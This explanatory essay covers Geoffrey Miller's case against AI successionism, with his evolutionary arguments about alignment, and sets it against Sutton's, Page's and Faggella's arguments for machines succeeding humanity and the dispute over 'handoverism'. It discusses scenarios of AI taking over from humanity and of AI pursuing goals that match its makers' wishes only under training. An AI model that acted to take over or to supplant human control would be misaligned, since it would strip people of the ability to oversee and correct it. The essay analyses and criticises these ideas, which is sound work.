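# Geoffrey Miller's opposition to AI successionism and post-human futures

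## Who Geoffrey Miller is and whom he argues against

Geoffrey Miller is an American evolutionary psychologist and a tenured associate professor at the University of New Mexico. He is also a vocal opponent of artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than any human, or all humans together, at almost every task. Much of what he says about ASI is the familiar warning that it could kill everyone. But he also argues against people who are unmoved by that warning because they would not much mind if machines replaced humanity as the leading form of intelligence. AI successionism is the view that AI may or should replace humanity in this role, and that the result would be acceptable or good. Miller instead wants human continuity, meaning that humans and their biological descendants survive and remain the ones who carry civilization on.

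### From neural networks to mate choice and back

Miller started out in AI. After a degree in biology and psychology at Columbia, he went to Stanford for his doctorate, where David Rumelhart, a leading neural-network researcher, was teaching. He told the podcast host Liron Shapira, in *Top Professor Condemns AGI Development*, that his first ten or twenty publications were mostly about machine learning. His work included genetic algorithms, programs that generate many candidate designs, keep the ones that perform best and recombine them into the next batch. Miller's *Curriculum Vitæ* (2025) lists his postdoctoral years at the University of Sussex as 1992–94. His interests there included evolutionary robotics, in which researchers evolve a robot's control program in the same way instead of writing it.

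These machines were meant to make decisions and act in the world, and that began to worry him. By the time his first child arrived in 1996, he had come to think this was "not necessarily an ethical career track to follow". His turn to psychology was less sudden than he makes it sound, since his 1994 dissertation was already about how the human brain evolved through runaway sexual selection, a process in which a taste in one sex and a trait in the other push each other to extremes. *The Mating Mind* (2000) presented the idea to general readers. In it he argued that language, art, humour and even kindness evolved in large part because people chose mates who were good at them.

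Miller moved to New Mexico in 2001 and spent most of the next two decades studying sexuality, intelligence, consumer behaviour and the signals people send about themselves. He returned to AI around 2015 through effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and puts much of its effort into preventing human extinction. He now lists among his research interests whether alignment, the task of getting an AI system to pursue what people intend or value, is feasible.

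### A forecast and a value judgement

People who argue about successionism often conflate the forecast that advanced AI might wipe out humanity with the value judgement that being replaced by AI would be acceptable, or even an improvement. Neither implies the other. Most people who work on AI safety take the forecast seriously because they find the prospect appalling. Someone else might welcome machine successors and expect a peaceful handover, with the last humans dying comfortably of old age. And an enthusiast can dismiss the risk of extinction while looking forward to a future with very few humans.

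The essay *The Memetics of AI Successionism* describes successionist ideologies as ones that present humanity's replacement as some mixture of "desirable, heroic, or inevitable". The word "inevitable" tends to cause confusion, because a forecast that humanity will be replaced is not by itself a reason to welcome it.

The distinction matters for reading Miller because he accepts the forecast as a serious possibility and rejects the value judgement outright, yet often attacks both together. If engineers showed that they could build an ASI that would never harm anyone against their will, most of his warnings about extinction would lose their force, but he would still disagree with people who would be content to see humanity superseded.

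### The targets, in order

The earliest clear target is effective accelerationism, or e/acc, an online movement that began in 2022. It wants AI developed as fast as possible and opposes regulating it. On 17 July 2023 Miller asked readers of the Effective Altruism Forum for intellectually and morally serious critiques of the movement. He described its followers as people who dismiss extinction risk, want no regulation of the industry and look forward to a "post-human" future of mostly machine intelligence. (A posthuman is an altered human or a machine that comes after humans and differs deeply from them.) Some who replied questioned whether the movement deserved a critique. One reader thought its arguments were unusually bad and its influence slight, and advised ignoring it. Another pointed out that the chief executive of the software company Notion and the president of the start-up investor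 Y Combinator had both adopted the label.

In an interview from about the same time, *Professor Geoffrey Miller, Part II*, Miller told the writer Art Keller, "My first allegiance is to the human species." They were discussing whether China might try to hobble the American AI industry for the good of the planet, and Miller was saying that he cared more about extinction than about which great power prevailed. He was contrasting loyalty to humanity with loyalty to the American power structure, not to machines, though the line also sounds like a motto for his whole position.

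Around the end of March 2024, Miller singled out Guillaume Verdon, the physicist who leads e/acc under the name Beff Jezos. Verdon had shared a *Wired* article hostile to effective altruism with the comment "It's over. We won". Miller took this to mean that the article had discredited everyone trying to slow "the glorious progress towards ASI replacing all of humanity". The phrase is Miller's sarcasm, and he qualified his interpretation with "presumably", so the post is good evidence of what he thinks e/acc wants but not of what Verdon said.

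In his July 2025 conversation with Shapira, Miller criticized accelerationists in general for saying that humanity is "a stepping stone species" whose successor will colonize the galaxy. At that point, his concern was mostly about the harm to aliens. He said that "maybe that's okay" if the galaxy is empty, but that otherwise humans would have released a swarm of self-replicating probes on everyone else, and "we are the baddies". Elsewhere in the interview he objected for the sake of people, saying that he wanted his "literal, biological descendants" to flourish for a very long time. He called rushing into ASI "absolutely foolish and reckless and frankly evil".

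### The National Conservatism speech

Miller made his most public attack in early September 2025 at the fifth National Conservatism conference in Washington, whose roughly 1,200 attendees included Trump administration officials and several senators. He spoke for fifteen minutes in the session "AI and the American Soul". On 11 September he posted the full text on the forum LessWrong as *My talk on AI risks at the National Conservatism conference last week* (geoffreymiller, 2025).

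He told the audience that ASI would ruin five things they cared about: survival, education, work, marriage and religion. He compared developing ASI to playing Russian roulette with the whole species, and said the experts disagreed only about whether the revolver held one round or five. But he had found that many listeners think extinction too speculative, so he spent most of his time on what he called the industry's best case. In that future, he said, artificial tutors would teach children the values of the San Francisco Bay Area. Unemployment would be permanent, because no human could retrain for a new job faster than an ASI could learn it. Families would live on welfare payments costing perhaps $20 trillion a year, for as long as the AI companies chose to fund them. Artificial lovers would make human partners look dull. On religion, he accused developers of summoning a "sand-god", a reference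 to the sand used to make silicon chips.

His remedy was to shut down all ASI development worldwide through regulation, treaties and shame. He said ASI developers should be treated as "betrayers of our species, traitors to our nation, apostates to our faith". He answered the objection that China would build it first by saying that the two countries were racing off a cliff, and that two players who both see the cliff have every reason to stop.

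The part about shame repeated an earlier argument. In May 2023 Miller had published an essay predicting that a moral backlash would slow AI down. He had told Keller that if the public came to see AI research the way it sees human trafficking, investors would withdraw their money and talented people would refuse the jobs. Regulation would then have public support, or might hardly be needed. The religious language was new, and he openly adapted it to his audience. He had told Shapira two months earlier that he was not religious. He introduced the text as an attempt to meet conservatives "where they are".

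Miller's speech contains less argument against successionism than its phrase about betraying the species suggests. The betrayers are people who build ASI, whatever they believe about its place in history. In the same speech, Miller said that the head of every major AI company had warned of extinction, which people who saw nothing to regret in it would be unlikely to do. He came closer to addressing successionism from the floor of the conference, where he told Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of the software company Palantir, that people in the AI industry see the human species as a biological "bootloader" for superintelligence. A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the real system. Some accelerationists do talk this way, but Miller was describing the industry "by and large" and did not say how many people in it hold this view.

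### The quarrel over whom he meant

The speech put off some natural allies on LessWrong, where many people had been worrying about AI for longer than Miller had been writing about it. They objected to his passage on religion, which described a "trendy millenarian cult" that expects ASI to meet all its material, social and spiritual needs. Miller called this faith the common denominator among "tech bros, AI devs, VCs, Rationalists, and effective accelerationists". Rationalists here are the community around LessWrong, which tries to reason more carefully and produced much of the early work on AI risk. Its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, wants ASI development stopped. Kaj Sotala, a longtime contributor, wrote that he had expected to applaud an appeal to conservatives but instead found Miller demonizing much of the AI safety community. He feared that listeners who believed the speech would discount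 the people who had studied the danger most.

Miller answered, again as geoffreymiller, that he had not called all Rationalists evil and considered himself one in many ways. "Common denominator", he wrote, "implies overlap, not total agreement". Many Rationalists had been central to the fight for AI safety. But many others had taken jobs at AI companies, and many had become accelerationists or transhumanists "who see humanity as a disposable stepping-stone to something better". (Transhumanists hold that people should use technology to go beyond the biological limits of human beings.)

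This is a strained reading of his own sentence. A common denominator is something all the members of a list share, and in the next line of the speech he told the audience that ASI would be prophet, savior and god "to them". The groups certainly overlap somewhat, since they share a city, friends and funders. That overlap doesn't show how many Rationalists think of humanity as disposable, and Miller says only that "many" do.

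Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, made a related objection with more success. Miller had written that society must stigmatize "anyone associated with building" advanced AI. Habryka supported stigmatizing the people responsible for building it, but objected that "associated" also covers people who make self-driving cars and people who work to stop ASI. Miller called this "all very reasonable" and largely agreed. He said he had no problem with narrow AI built for one task (he advises a matchmaking company that uses it) and wished there were better terms to separate such work from attempts to build a "Sand God". In an earlier LessWrong thread on press coverage of the conference, the two had disagreed about Miller's posts on X. Habryka thought they broke the norms of reasonable discourse, and Miller replied that X is for influence and persuasion and has its own standards.

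The concession narrows the target to people trying to build ASI, but that group still includes both those who would welcome humanity's replacement and those who dread it but are building ASI anyway.

### How likely he thinks extinction is

When Shapira asked Miller in July 2025 for his "P(doom)", slang for the probability that AI causes catastrophe, Miller said 50%. He thought sensible behaviour could lower the figure to as little as 5% this century, and real stupidity could raise it to 80%. In the September speech he put his estimate at "well over 50%".

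The two figures may not measure the same thing, so Miller could have held both views at once rather than growing more alarmed over the summer. The July figure allowed for anything people might do, including changing course. In the speech he defined P(doom) as the probability that ASI "would doom humanity to imminent extinction", which sounds like the risk once ASI has been built. Miller had complained on the Effective Altruism Forum that P(doom) is a poor measure because "it isn't conditioned on anything we actually do about AI risk".

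He also told the conference that the more people know about AI, the higher their estimate. When a reader of the forum version asked for evidence, he narrowed this to people who know about AI risk and AI safety. The narrower claim is more plausible, but it is weaker evidence because people who are already frightened are more likely to study the subject.

The September figure is the latest known. Miller posted on the forum in February 2026 to ask for short introductions to AI safety for bright students, and on 17 March 2026 to argue that ASI will not "magically cure all diseases". In an undated comment written after the speech, geoffreymiller accused Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic of betraying AI safety for billions of dollars, and called Anthropic "shamelessly evil". He accused them of greed and self-deception, but not of wanting machines to replace humanity.

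Richard Sutton and Larry Page have both spoken for something like this view, but Miller is not known to have named either of them. Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (the training of AI systems by reward), discusses succession to AI with Dwarkesh Patel in *Richard Sutton*. The view of Page, Google's co-founder, comes second-hand from an argument recounted in the book *Life 3.0* and repeated in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, which draws on a *Wall Street Journal* essay. The essay calls the position a niche one with influential believers. Miller mentions neither man in his National Conservatism speech, or in any forum comment, interview or X post found so far. He has posted on X some 80,000 times, so a mention may well exist. Until one is found, Sutton and Page are best treated as leading holders of the view he attacks rather than as opponents he has singled out.

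## The case for letting AI succeed humanity

Sutton has made the fullest public argument for letting AI succeed humanity, and he is still trying to build that AI. He won the 2024 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he left Keen, programmer John Carmack's AI company, in July 2026 to start his own laboratory.

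### Why Sutton thinks succession is inevitable

In September 2025, Sutton told Patel that his forecast rested on four premises: no government or organization gives humanity a single point of view, and people don't agree on how to run the world; researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works; they won't stop at the human level; and over time the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power. He concluded that succession "to digital intelligence or augmented humans" is inevitable. A world run by technologically enhanced people would therefore also fit his forecast.

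Sutton repeated the four premises in Beijing in June 2026, in a debate with the anthropologist Xiang Biao. The edited Chinese transcript, Sina's *关于AI未来，图灵奖得主萨顿与人文学者项飙的一场激辩* (2026), shows more clearly how they fit together. In his argument, power tends to flow toward greater intelligence, and people who can't agree on how to run the world can do little to stop it.

He does not think the moment is close. *“经验时代”的ChatGPT时刻何时到来？* (Jin [金], 2026) reported that in July 2026 he gave a 10% chance that people will understand intelligence deeply by 2030 and a 50% chance by 2040. Two days earlier, he had called current AI useful but weak and unreliable, according to iFeng's *图灵奖得主重磅发言* (2026). He said this before the autumn's breakthroughs in mathematics, but his argument does not depend on a particular date.

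The premises about power and consensus are easier to dispute. The cleverest people rarely hold the most power in human societies, so Sutton has to assume a gap more like the one between humans and other animals. Xiang doubted that a lack of consensus would leave everyone helpless. He expected social strain to become politically intolerable before AI could replace humanity, forcing governments to intervene. The great powers might then step back, somewhat as they did over nuclear weapons in the 1950s. Rivals can agree on one limit without agreeing on how to run the world. If they might do so here, succession could still be likely but not inevitable.

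### Why he would welcome it

Sutton told Patel that succession could turn out well or badly, so the forecast does not settle how people should feel about it. He urges them to feel proud, because people have tried for thousands of years to understand their own minds, and building a mind would show that they had succeeded.

He then asks his listeners to take the point of view of the universe, which he says has passed through ages of dust, stars and life and is now entering an age of design. Living things can replicate without understanding what they produce, as when parents have an intelligent child without knowing how intelligence works. A designer conceives of a thing before making it, and so can change it deliberately and fast. AI would be a designed thing that can itself design. In Beijing, Sutton called humans the catalysts, midwives or pioneers of this age.

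Xiang replied that AI is largely a product of the age of replication, because large language models depend on the enormous amount of text that industrial and bureaucratic societies have produced. The objection has some force against Sutton, who values design because designers understand what they make, and who himself says that today's models mostly return human knowledge to people.

Sutton also thinks people can choose to see AIs as their offspring and celebrate what they achieve. In comments to the *Wall Street Journal*, excerpted on Slashdot, he asked whether parents would want a button to turn off a child who did the wrong thing. Patel doubted that kinship is much of a reason to hand over power. He said that Nazis were human too, and nobody would happily give power to a future generation of them. Sutton answered that most people have never had much influence over who controls states or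 atom bombs, and that he is open to change because the present situation is "pretty bad". Patel pointed out, using the example of the Bolshevik Revolution, that a bad present is not a reason to accept whatever comes next.

Sutton used to be blunter about resistance. Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* quotes him as saying the machines may "displace us from existence" and that people should not resist. By 2025 he was warning Patel against a sense of entitlement among those who "are here first". He thought it "kind of aggressive" to insist on one future for everyone, since people want different futures and will fight over them. In Beijing he said trying to control the outcome would probably backfire. He rejected strict regulation, arguing that certain groups were deliberately amplifying fears of AI and that a few institutions should not hold the power to regulate it.

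Yet he also told Patel that any change should be voluntary, which is hard to reconcile with succession being inevitable. In Beijing he answered that each person remains free to become a novelist or a philosopher instead of building AI, but that everyone's choices together produce a trend no one can stop. This makes succession voluntary for the people who build AI but gives no say to anyone else who would have to live with the result.

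When the *Journal* asked Sutton whether he would be at peace with AIs wiping out humanity, he said there was nothing sacred about human DNA, and that it would be OK if humans really were "holding the universe back". He did not explain how anyone could tell whether they were. His remarks suggest he would consider a succession bad if someone imposed it by force or if it left the universe less interesting.

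### Larry Page's quarrel with Elon Musk

In *Life 3.0*, the physicist Max Tegmark recounts an argument between Larry Page and Elon Musk. Torres (2025) quotes the key passage in *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity*. Page held that digital life is the "natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution, and that the outcome is "almost certain to be good" if people let digital minds be free and don't try to stop or enslave them. On this view, the main thing to fear is human interference. The wording is Tegmark's summary, however, and may leave out qualifications Page made.

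Musk has said that Page called him a speciesist, meaning someone who gives a being's interests less weight only because it belongs to another species. Musk was part of the quarrel, and his account makes him look good, as a defender of humanity.

Press accounts give different dates for the conversation. Slashdot's summary gives 2017. Landymore's *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind* places it at Musk's birthday party in 2015, and Sigal Samuel's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (Vox, 2026) also gives 2015. Tegmark published his book in 2017, which probably explains the later date, so 2015 is the better one.

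### What would count as a bad succession

The idea predates these men's disputes about it. In 1987 the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote "This is the end", and meant it as good news. In his view, human genes, after four billion years of competing with one another, had undermined their own success by producing minds that could build their own replacements. *In Silicon Valley, the End of Humanity Has Always Been Part of the Plan* (Wright, 2026) describes how Moravec expected human minds to move into computer code and machines to become descendants that people could be proud of. Since his pride depends on descent, machines that carried nothing human forward would presumably disappoint him.

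Effective accelerationism (e/acc) appeals to thermodynamics. Its founding texts draw on the physicist Jeremy England's hypothesis that matter with a steady supply of energy tends to arrange itself in ways that absorb and dissipate more of it. Living things do this well, intelligent ones do it better, and a civilization of superintelligent machines might do it best. Verdon therefore speaks of "having faith" in the universe's drive toward intelligence, and Samuel quotes him as writing that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate". By this standard, a future is bad if growth stalls, whoever is in charge. But the physics alone gives no reason to prefer a galaxy of happy minds to one of unconscious factories that use as much energy.

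Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, does draw that distinction. His "worthy successor" is a posthuman intelligence so capable and morally valuable that a person would gladly let it, rather than humanity, decide the future of life. He compares consciousness to a flame and humanity to the torch that carries it. He thinks people should let machines carry the flame if they could take it further and enjoy kinds of bliss and value that humans can't imagine. An AI that felt nothing would put the flame out, so it would fail his test however clever it was. The British astronomer Martin Rees told Faggella in an interview that humans should step aside if the machines are conscious. No one yet has a reliable test for consciousness in machines.

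The philosopher Derek Shiller, whom Torres also quotes, makes an argument that doesn't rely on a cosmic destiny. Resources are finite, and those that keep humans alive might one day support artificial creatures with better lives. When they can, he argues, the kind thing to do is to have artificial children instead of natural ones and engineer humanity's extinction. This reasoning gives no support to succession by creatures whose lives would be no better than ours. It is probably the hardest version of the case to answer, because anyone who rejects it has to deny that artificial lives could be better or explain why people may keep resources that would do more good elsewhere.

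Even Yudkowsky has said he would ultimately trade humanity for superintelligences that cared about each other and had fun, if that were the only way to get them and it would work reliably. Torres lists him among the advocates of replacement, but he was answering a hypothetical question, and his answer depended heavily on those conditions.

Torres distinguishes terminal extinction, in which *Homo sapiens* dies out, from final extinction, in which it dies out without leaving successors. Torres argues that people like Faggella and Shiller object only to final extinction. This slightly oversimplifies Faggella's view, since he would also regard an unworthy successor as a disaster.

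### How many people believe this

In his October 2025 *Wall Street Journal* essay, David A. Price called people who hold this view "cheerful apocalyptics". He had thought of AI people as either optimists who expected alignment to work or pessimists who feared extinction, and was surprised to meet some who asked why people worried about extinction. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier told him that such talk was common at AI researchers' dinners and parties, though Lanier thought few people held the view.

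Samuel goes further and says that successionism is not a fringe view. Her main evidence is a symposium that Faggella held in New York in September 2025, whose guests came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and think tanks that shape American AI policy. One researcher at an AI company told her it would be fine if no humans survived, because AIs had learned from human writing and the human spirit would live on in them. Others wanted to merge with machines. The guest list shows that the idea has reached influential places. But Faggella told one speaker, a former congressman who wanted AI to remain a tool, that this was "probably the only room in the country" where most people would disagree with him. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) also reports overhearing people in San Francisco say it would be acceptable for humans to disappear, but doubts that the position is common.

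Wright's article for Gizmodo counts too many people as supporters of AI succession. He includes the investor Peter Thiel, who hesitated when an interviewer asked whether the human race should survive, but then said yes and described people transforming their own bodies. Wright also includes another investor, Marc Andreessen, while describing a manifesto in which Andreessen imagines humanity as master of the cosmos, which is close to the opposite of stepping aside for AI.

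Musk's position is less clear. On 5 October 2026 he posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) reports that many readers took this as an endorsement of replacement. Miller responded with a post about a mask being "torn off". Endorsing replacement would be a striking change for Musk, who had once taken humanity's side against Page. But he did not say that people should disappear, and he has also predicted that humans will live alongside superintelligence like pet Labradors, which would mean they survive, though with little dignity.

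In *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, Torres (2026) objects to the label because journalists who write only about machine successors overlook a larger group in Silicon Valley who want altered or uploaded humans to take over from the present species. Many of these people reject AI successionism because they intend to be the successors themselves. This is a good point, and Sutton's own phrase about augmented humans supports it. Torres's examples are weaker. They include Sam Altman, who has talked of merging with machines, and Dario Amodei, who has written about radically modifying human biology. Torres concedes that Amodei would probably never say publicly that the species should die out, but argues that posthumans would have no reason to keep ordinary humans around. That prediction may be sound, but it does not show that Amodei wants the species to die out.

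### Handing over decisions is a different proposal

A separate dispute began in November 2026 over what Teslo calls "handoverism", the idea that humanity should survive but entrust the direction of its future to AI. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported on 25 November that some Anthropic employees think people will, and in many cases should, give authority to superintelligent systems. Supporters compare this to giving up driving once self-driving cars are safer. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that nobody should accept a "handover" of society, and Altman called the idea of a gradual one "terrible". Dean Ball of OpenAI told Mills that expecting a handover is extremely common in AI safety circles, but that the people who expect one don't always think it would be good.

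Amodei answered the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted to surrender human free will. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, reported that Amodei wanted AI to remain subject to democratic processes and distinguished AI that governs society from AI that completes a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Axios, which had published Mills's report, stood by it. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that he had not addressed his earlier remarks on the subject. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thought that Amodei's writings and his colleagues' statements suggested otherwise.

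Amodei's distinction accounts for much of what Mills quotes, such as Amodei's comment that people will want to hand "life-critical" decisions to AI. It fits less well with his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, where he imagined AI systems distributing resources across an economy. That would be a form of government, though he offered it as only one possibility and said the rules could come from human values.

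People can support handing authority to AI because they see it as the best protection against human extinction. But a permanent handover could end human continuity without killing anyone, since people would no longer be the ones carrying on civilization.

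## Miller's evolutionary arguments for human continuity

Miller draws three arguments for human continuity from his own field. First, evolution took a very long time to deal with a problem much like alignment, so engineers may need far longer than they expect. Second, human nature arose by luck and might not arise again. Third, there is no reason to hurry on the timescale of a species. He made these points in conversation and in forum posts over several years, and he didn't present them as a single case.

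### Genes, brains and machines

Miller treats the evolution of brains as an alignment problem, because natural selection had to produce brains that behave in ways that spread the genes that build them. He reasoned with Shapira roughly as follows. Selection took tens or hundreds of millions of years to produce nervous systems that reliably helped genes survive and reproduce, and the fit is still imperfect. People who build an ASI will be in much the same position as the genes, because they will be making something far cleverer than themselves and hoping that it acts in their interests. So there is no reason to think they will manage to align it in a few years.

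Miller gave a fuller version on 26 May 2023, in an essay on "biomimetic alignment" for the Effective Altruism Forum. He wrote that biologists make good predictions by treating genes as if they wanted things, though they don't literally want anything. He asked readers to imagine an animal some 540 million years ago, when elaborate brains and eyes were new. Learning from reward is risky for such an animal because nothing in the environment is labelled as a reward. The animal's wiring determines what it finds rewarding, and the wiring can be wrong. An animal that finds it rewarding to swim towards large creatures with sharp teeth will get better at it until one of them eats it, while one that finds fertile members of its own species repellent may live longer but will leave no young.

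He illustrated the point with a 1991 simulation by David Ackley and Michael Littman, whose artificial creatures lived among food, obstacles and carnivores. Each creature had one neural network that chose its actions and learned from experience. A second network, fixed for life by the creature's simulated genes, judged how well the creature was doing. In the first generations these judgments were very inaccurate, so learning only made the creatures more likely to kill themselves. After many generations, selection had improved the judgments, and the creatures learned useful behaviour quickly.

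Selection gave animals a large collection of separate preferences and aversions rather than a single drive to reproduce. Miller uses mate choice to explain why. An animal can't learn from experience which mates will give it thriving offspring, because the results come far too late, and many invertebrates die before they see their young. Its preferences and aversions respond instead to cues that went along with successful reproduction in the past. Miller infers that engineers shouldn't count on one clever reward function to align an AI.

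These preferences work only while the cues are still linked to reproduction. Evolutionary mismatch occurs when that link breaks and an evolved drive no longer serves the survival or reproduction it evolved to serve. For most of human history, for example, a desire for sex was enough to produce children, and a separate wish to leave as many descendants as possible would have added little. Modern contraception lets people satisfy the desire without having children. Their brains still work normally and pursue the same thing as before, but fewer copies of their genes reach the next generation. An AI could fail its makers in the same way if it became very good at pursuing something that matched their wishes only under training conditions.

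Miller's analogy compares humanity to genes and AI to the people who use contraception. But hardly anyone who uses contraception feels sorry for their genes, so a successionist could accept the analogy as a case of AI outgrowing its makers' purposes. The argument works as a warning only for people who already want humanity to prevail over AI.

Evolution is also a poor guide to how long alignment will take. Selection has no foresight and can't diagnose a fault and correct it. An alignment researcher who replied to Miller's essay pointed out that evolution solves every problem through vast trial and error, whether or not a human engineer would find it easy. The amount of failure is therefore not evidence of how hard a problem is for engineers. Dinosaurs took tens of millions of years to give rise to birds, while the Wright brothers went from their first experiments to powered flight in about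 four years.

Pope estimates in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that if a brain updates itself twice a second, it does so about 1.2 billion times in a twenty-year generation. Even if only one ten-thousandth of what people learn passes into their shared culture, he estimates that culture still advances about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution. Pope was arguing against a different prediction, that AI's abilities will suddenly outpace its alignment. But his figures also suggest that counting generations of natural selection is a poor way to measure how fast anything that learns within a lifetime can change.

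Engineers may even be able to copy evolution's solution. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes the work of the researcher Steven Byrnes, who divides the brain into a learning part, which models the world and makes plans, and a steering part, which trains the learning part from within. If neuroscientists can work out how the steering part works, AI developers might not have to repeat evolution's search. Miller has little reason to object, since biomimetic design means borrowing solutions from nature. But evolution's solution may not be quite what developers need, because it made animals look after themselves and their kin, and a machine with similar drives might do the same.

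Miller's argument doesn't depend on a strict minimum time for solving alignment, and he told Shapira that it might take ten years, a hundred or ten thousand. The stronger part of his argument is that evolution could fail repeatedly, going through quadrillions of animals with badly tuned rewards, whereas people who build one ASI that they can't control may not get a second try. Foresight will help them only to the extent that they can predict something smarter than they are. This is a good reason to distrust a schedule of a few years, but it doesn't support Miller's hunch that alignment is unsolvable even in principle, since by his own account evolution has solved the nearest equivalent fairly well in millions of species.

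### A lucky human nature

Miller told Shapira that humans have a far broader range of experiences, emotions and abilities than anyone could reasonably have expected from biological evolution, including language, art, music, humour, social life and sex. He called the chances of all this emerging in the planet's first intelligent species "kind of miraculous", by which he meant good luck, and worried that people would squander it out of greed and hubris. This supports human continuity only if the combination is valuable and whatever replaced humanity would probably lack it.

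Miller had earlier given much less weight to the luck involved. Todd and Miller (2017), in *The Evolutionary Psychology of Extraterrestrial Intelligence*, argued that intelligent aliens would probably share several adaptations with people, because life elsewhere would face similar problems and evolution tends to build new abilities out of old ones. For example, food and mates come in patches, so animals need rules for when to stay and when to move on. Minds seem to reuse these rules for more abstract searches. People asked to name as many animals as they can in three minutes typically list big cats until they get stuck, then jump to pets or seafood. Todd and Miller also expected aliens to feel disgust, because parasites exist wherever there is life, and to show off their intelligence to choosy mates.

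They also wrote that "most intelligent species" produce art, music, stories and humour, largely to attract mates, friends and status. They warned that aliens who had met a few other civilizations might find human culture predictable and dull. These claims are hard to reconcile with the idea of a near-miracle.

Perhaps intelligence is rare, but art tends to follow once a species has it. Universe Today's *Alien Minds Part II*, which reports on a talk by Miller, notes that of the millions of lineages since complex life appeared, only one led to a technological civilization. It calls this outcome "quirky and contingent". That is consistent with the 2017 paper, since most intelligent species could make music even if there were very few of them. But Miller told Shapira that even an intelligent species might easily have turned out without the rest. With only one example, nobody can say how likely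 either event was.

The 2017 paper helps Miller's case more when the successors are machines. Todd and Miller limited their predictions to minds that evolved naturally, and said that engineered intelligence "may break free of traditional adaptation pathways". If music and jokes began partly as courtship, an ASI with no history of courtship has no such reason to care about them. It could still produce them, having learned from people, and Miller concedes that AI already makes "pretty good" music and endless kitschy art. But successionists who expect a machine to enjoy any of it are guessing as much as he is.

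Sharing adaptations wouldn't guarantee a shared outlook, either. In Cato Unbound's *Extraterrestrial Evolutionary Psychology* (2014), the anthropologist Jerome Barkow imagines a species that became intelligent through a long struggle with a rival species, rather than through competition among its own bands. Its members might be reflexively hostile to every other intelligent species and regard peace with aliens as insane. Even if they had art and humour, they could be terrible successors to humanity.

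Miller's argument is weakest where it infers value from rarity. Every species, including tapeworms, has its own nature. Rarity makes losing something worse only when there is some other reason to think it is good, because then the loss might be permanent. Miller also allows that there may be forms of value that ASIs could appreciate and that humans haven't yet imagined. He was arguing for humility about what to release into the galaxy, but Faggella could quote this in favour of a worthy successor.

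### Ten years or ten thousand

Miller told Shapira that human extinction in 2100 or 2200 would be just as bad as extinction in the next ten years, whether the victims were his own children or their distant descendants. He wants the human line to continue, and on that timescale a century of caution is a small sacrifice. He cited Frank Herbert's *Dune* novels, set in a far future without thinking machines, and said he would count another 10,000 years of human civilization without ASI as a win.

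Miller's comparison is wrong if taken literally, because well over ten billion more people would get to live if humanity lasted until 2200 instead of 2035. That is few compared with everyone who might be born over the next 10,000 years, which is presumably what he has in mind. But if extinction in 2200 is as bad as extinction now, the pause he proposes achieves nothing by merely postponing a fatal ASI until then. The pause has to improve the odds of survival, either because people use it to solve alignment or because they decide never to build ASI.

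Miller leaves both possibilities open. He said that if people in a hundred or a thousand years thought they had a good strategy for controlling ASI, he would trust their judgement. They might even arrive at something like the Culture, the civilization in Iain M. Banks's novels, where trillions of humans live in wealth and leisure while artificial minds make the main decisions. Miller called this "a great outcome if we can get it right". This is surprising from him, because the humans in the Culture survive but don't really carry civilization on themselves. When Shapira suggested that handing over to a good AI would eventually be the right choice, Miller replied "Yeah, maybe", and admitted to "kind of a humanist bias" in favour of his biological descendants. His argument from timescale supports waiting but doesn't settle which outcome people should wait for.

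A long enough wait would also change the human nature Miller wants to preserve. Natural selection has altered people since they began farming about 10,000 years ago, for instance by enabling many adults to digest milk. Miller says he would be happy with 100,000 years of human progress, and the changes over that time could be much larger. Genetic engineering could cause them far sooner. His descendants might lose their taste for music or their sense of humour and still be his descendants. He would then have to choose between his family line and the human nature he considers so lucky.

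### From evolution to value

Many people who write about AI treat evolution as though it had a direction. In a passage that Torres quotes, Samuel describes successionists who, like Page, see AI as the next step in cosmic evolution and as humanity's rightful heir. Even if AI did come next, that wouldn't make it the rightful heir. *Darwin in the machine* (Nugen, 2025) examines how AI researchers, who have long borrowed ideas from evolution, sometimes go further and imagine AI as a non-human species under the same pressures as living things. In *Biology don't care* (2026), on Pharyngula, the biologist P. Z. Myers complained that AI advocates use evolutionary concepts in a "crude, mangled, ignorant way".

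Miller has endorsed a similar criticism of e/acc. In the forum thread he began in July 2023, a commenter accused Verdon and others of deriving humanity's purpose from the physics of entropy. The commenter called this the naturalistic fallacy, the mistake of inferring that something is good because nature does it. Miller answered "well said" and called the comment accurate. He then wrote mostly about the movement's macho rhetoric, so he may have been agreeing with the comment as a whole more than with this particular argument.

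He sometimes comes close to making the same mistake. He told Shapira that brains have many ways to get distracted from "mainline evolution", and that human extinction would be a "massive fail" on the evolutionary timescale. But evolution has no main line, and a couple who use contraception haven't strayed from a path they ought to be on. Most species that have ever lived are extinct, and nothing in biology makes that a failure.

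Mostly, though, Miller starts from love of humanity and brings in the biology afterwards. He explained his difference from accelerationists by saying that he loves his life, his children, his wife and his career, and that this might be "just a temperamental difference". Someone who starts there can properly use evolution to work out how easily people could lose what he loves and how hard it would be to replace. But facts about evolution won't persuade anyone who doesn't share that love.

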